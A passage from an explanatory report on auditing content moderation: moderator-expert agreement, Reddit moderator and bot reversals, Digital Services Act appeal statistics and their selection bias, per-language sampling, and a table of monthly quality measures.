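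Tian and colleagues recommend measuring both how often reviewers agree with each other and how often they agree with experts. If reviewers often disagree with each other, the policy may be unclear or their training inadequate. If they agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding. Google likewise judged its video hints against the decisions of experienced reviewers who had no productivity targets. Experts should explain their corrections, because a post that they also disagree about may reveal a gap in the policy.

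*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. In about one in seven cases, one moderator or bot approved a comment and another removed it. The paper's figures for the bots' role are hard to reconcile. Cases involving a bot made up 46% of the disputed actions, yet 87% of disputes began with a bot's decision and ended with a person's.

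Many of the reversals corrected mistakes made by crude word filters. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Trolling and coordinated disruption by outside groups were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, probably because moderators have to guess what the writer intended.

When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer. The researchers treated the last decision as correct, but seniority doesn't prove it was right. Their data ends in November 2022 and includes a dispute only if somebody looked at the comment again. If a bot and every moderator allow a new variant, it never appears as a disagreement.

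### What successful appeals can reveal

Appeals are another source of corrections. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so a 30% reversal rate on appeal does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 200 of them by mistake. If half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2% of the others do, there are 100 justified appeals and 196 unjustified ones. The platform would reverse 34% of the contested decisions, although only 2% of its removals were mistakes.

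The selection is even stronger for appeals outside the platforms. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to a certified independent body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, note that these external appeals will always be a fraction of internal ones. They also argue that the fees platforms pay encourage the bodies to handle many cases rather than decide them well.

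Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It overturned about three-quarters of the decisions for which it could review the content. It says platforms do not supply the content in most disputes about suspended accounts. An earlier overturn rate of over three-quarters also included decisions overturned for reasons other than being incorrect, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*.

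EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre examined disputes over more than 1,000 reported scams that platforms had left up, and found that 86% broke the platforms' rules. The sample includes only cases that somebody chose to pursue, so the figure doesn't measure how often platforms mishandle scam reports in general. It does show that a platform could find many mistakes by re-examining rejected scam reports.

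### Results by language

An overall recall of 80%, like Meta's average error rate, can hide much poorer results in a smaller language, and a general sample may not reveal them. If 2% of posts are in Kiswahili, a sample of 50,000 unflagged posts contains about 1,000 of them. Finding no violations among these would be weak evidence of safety, because this would still happen about 5% of the time if the violation rate were 0.3%, which is 15 times the overall rate in the example. The platform can take a larger share of its sample from smaller languages and weight the results to correct the overall estimate, as Pinterest does for risk scores. It can also combine several weeks of results.

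A low rate of violations may also mean only that reviewers didn't know the language or the local context well enough to recognise them.

### Measures and their warning signs

A platform could calculate these measures every month for each rule and, where samples are large enough, for each language.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, with its 95% range | Blind review of random unflagged posts | The range falls clearly below earlier ones, or several misses have the same form |
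| Prevalence by views | Weighted daily sample | Prevalence rises while removals stay level |
| Precision of flags | Blind review of random flagged posts | Precision drops after a change to a detector or policy |
| Known violations overlooked | Confirmed violations slipped into the sample | Moderators miss so many that the recall estimate is too high |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | The same posts judged with and without suggestions | Moderators repeat the software's mistakes, but blind reviewers do not |
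| Agreement between moderators | Kappa from two independent decisions | Low agreement on one rule, which may need clearer wording |
| Agreement with experts | Expert review of a random sample | Moderators agree with each other but not with the experts |
| Model's score on a fixed expert set | The same model and posts, tested again | Any significant change, which suggests a technical fault |
| Successful appeals | Reversals counted separately for removals and for posts left up | Several reversals involve the same bank entry, rule or type of post |
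| "Harmful but not covered" decisions | Count and group moderators' notes | Similar cases accumulate without a policy decision, or moderators never use the button |
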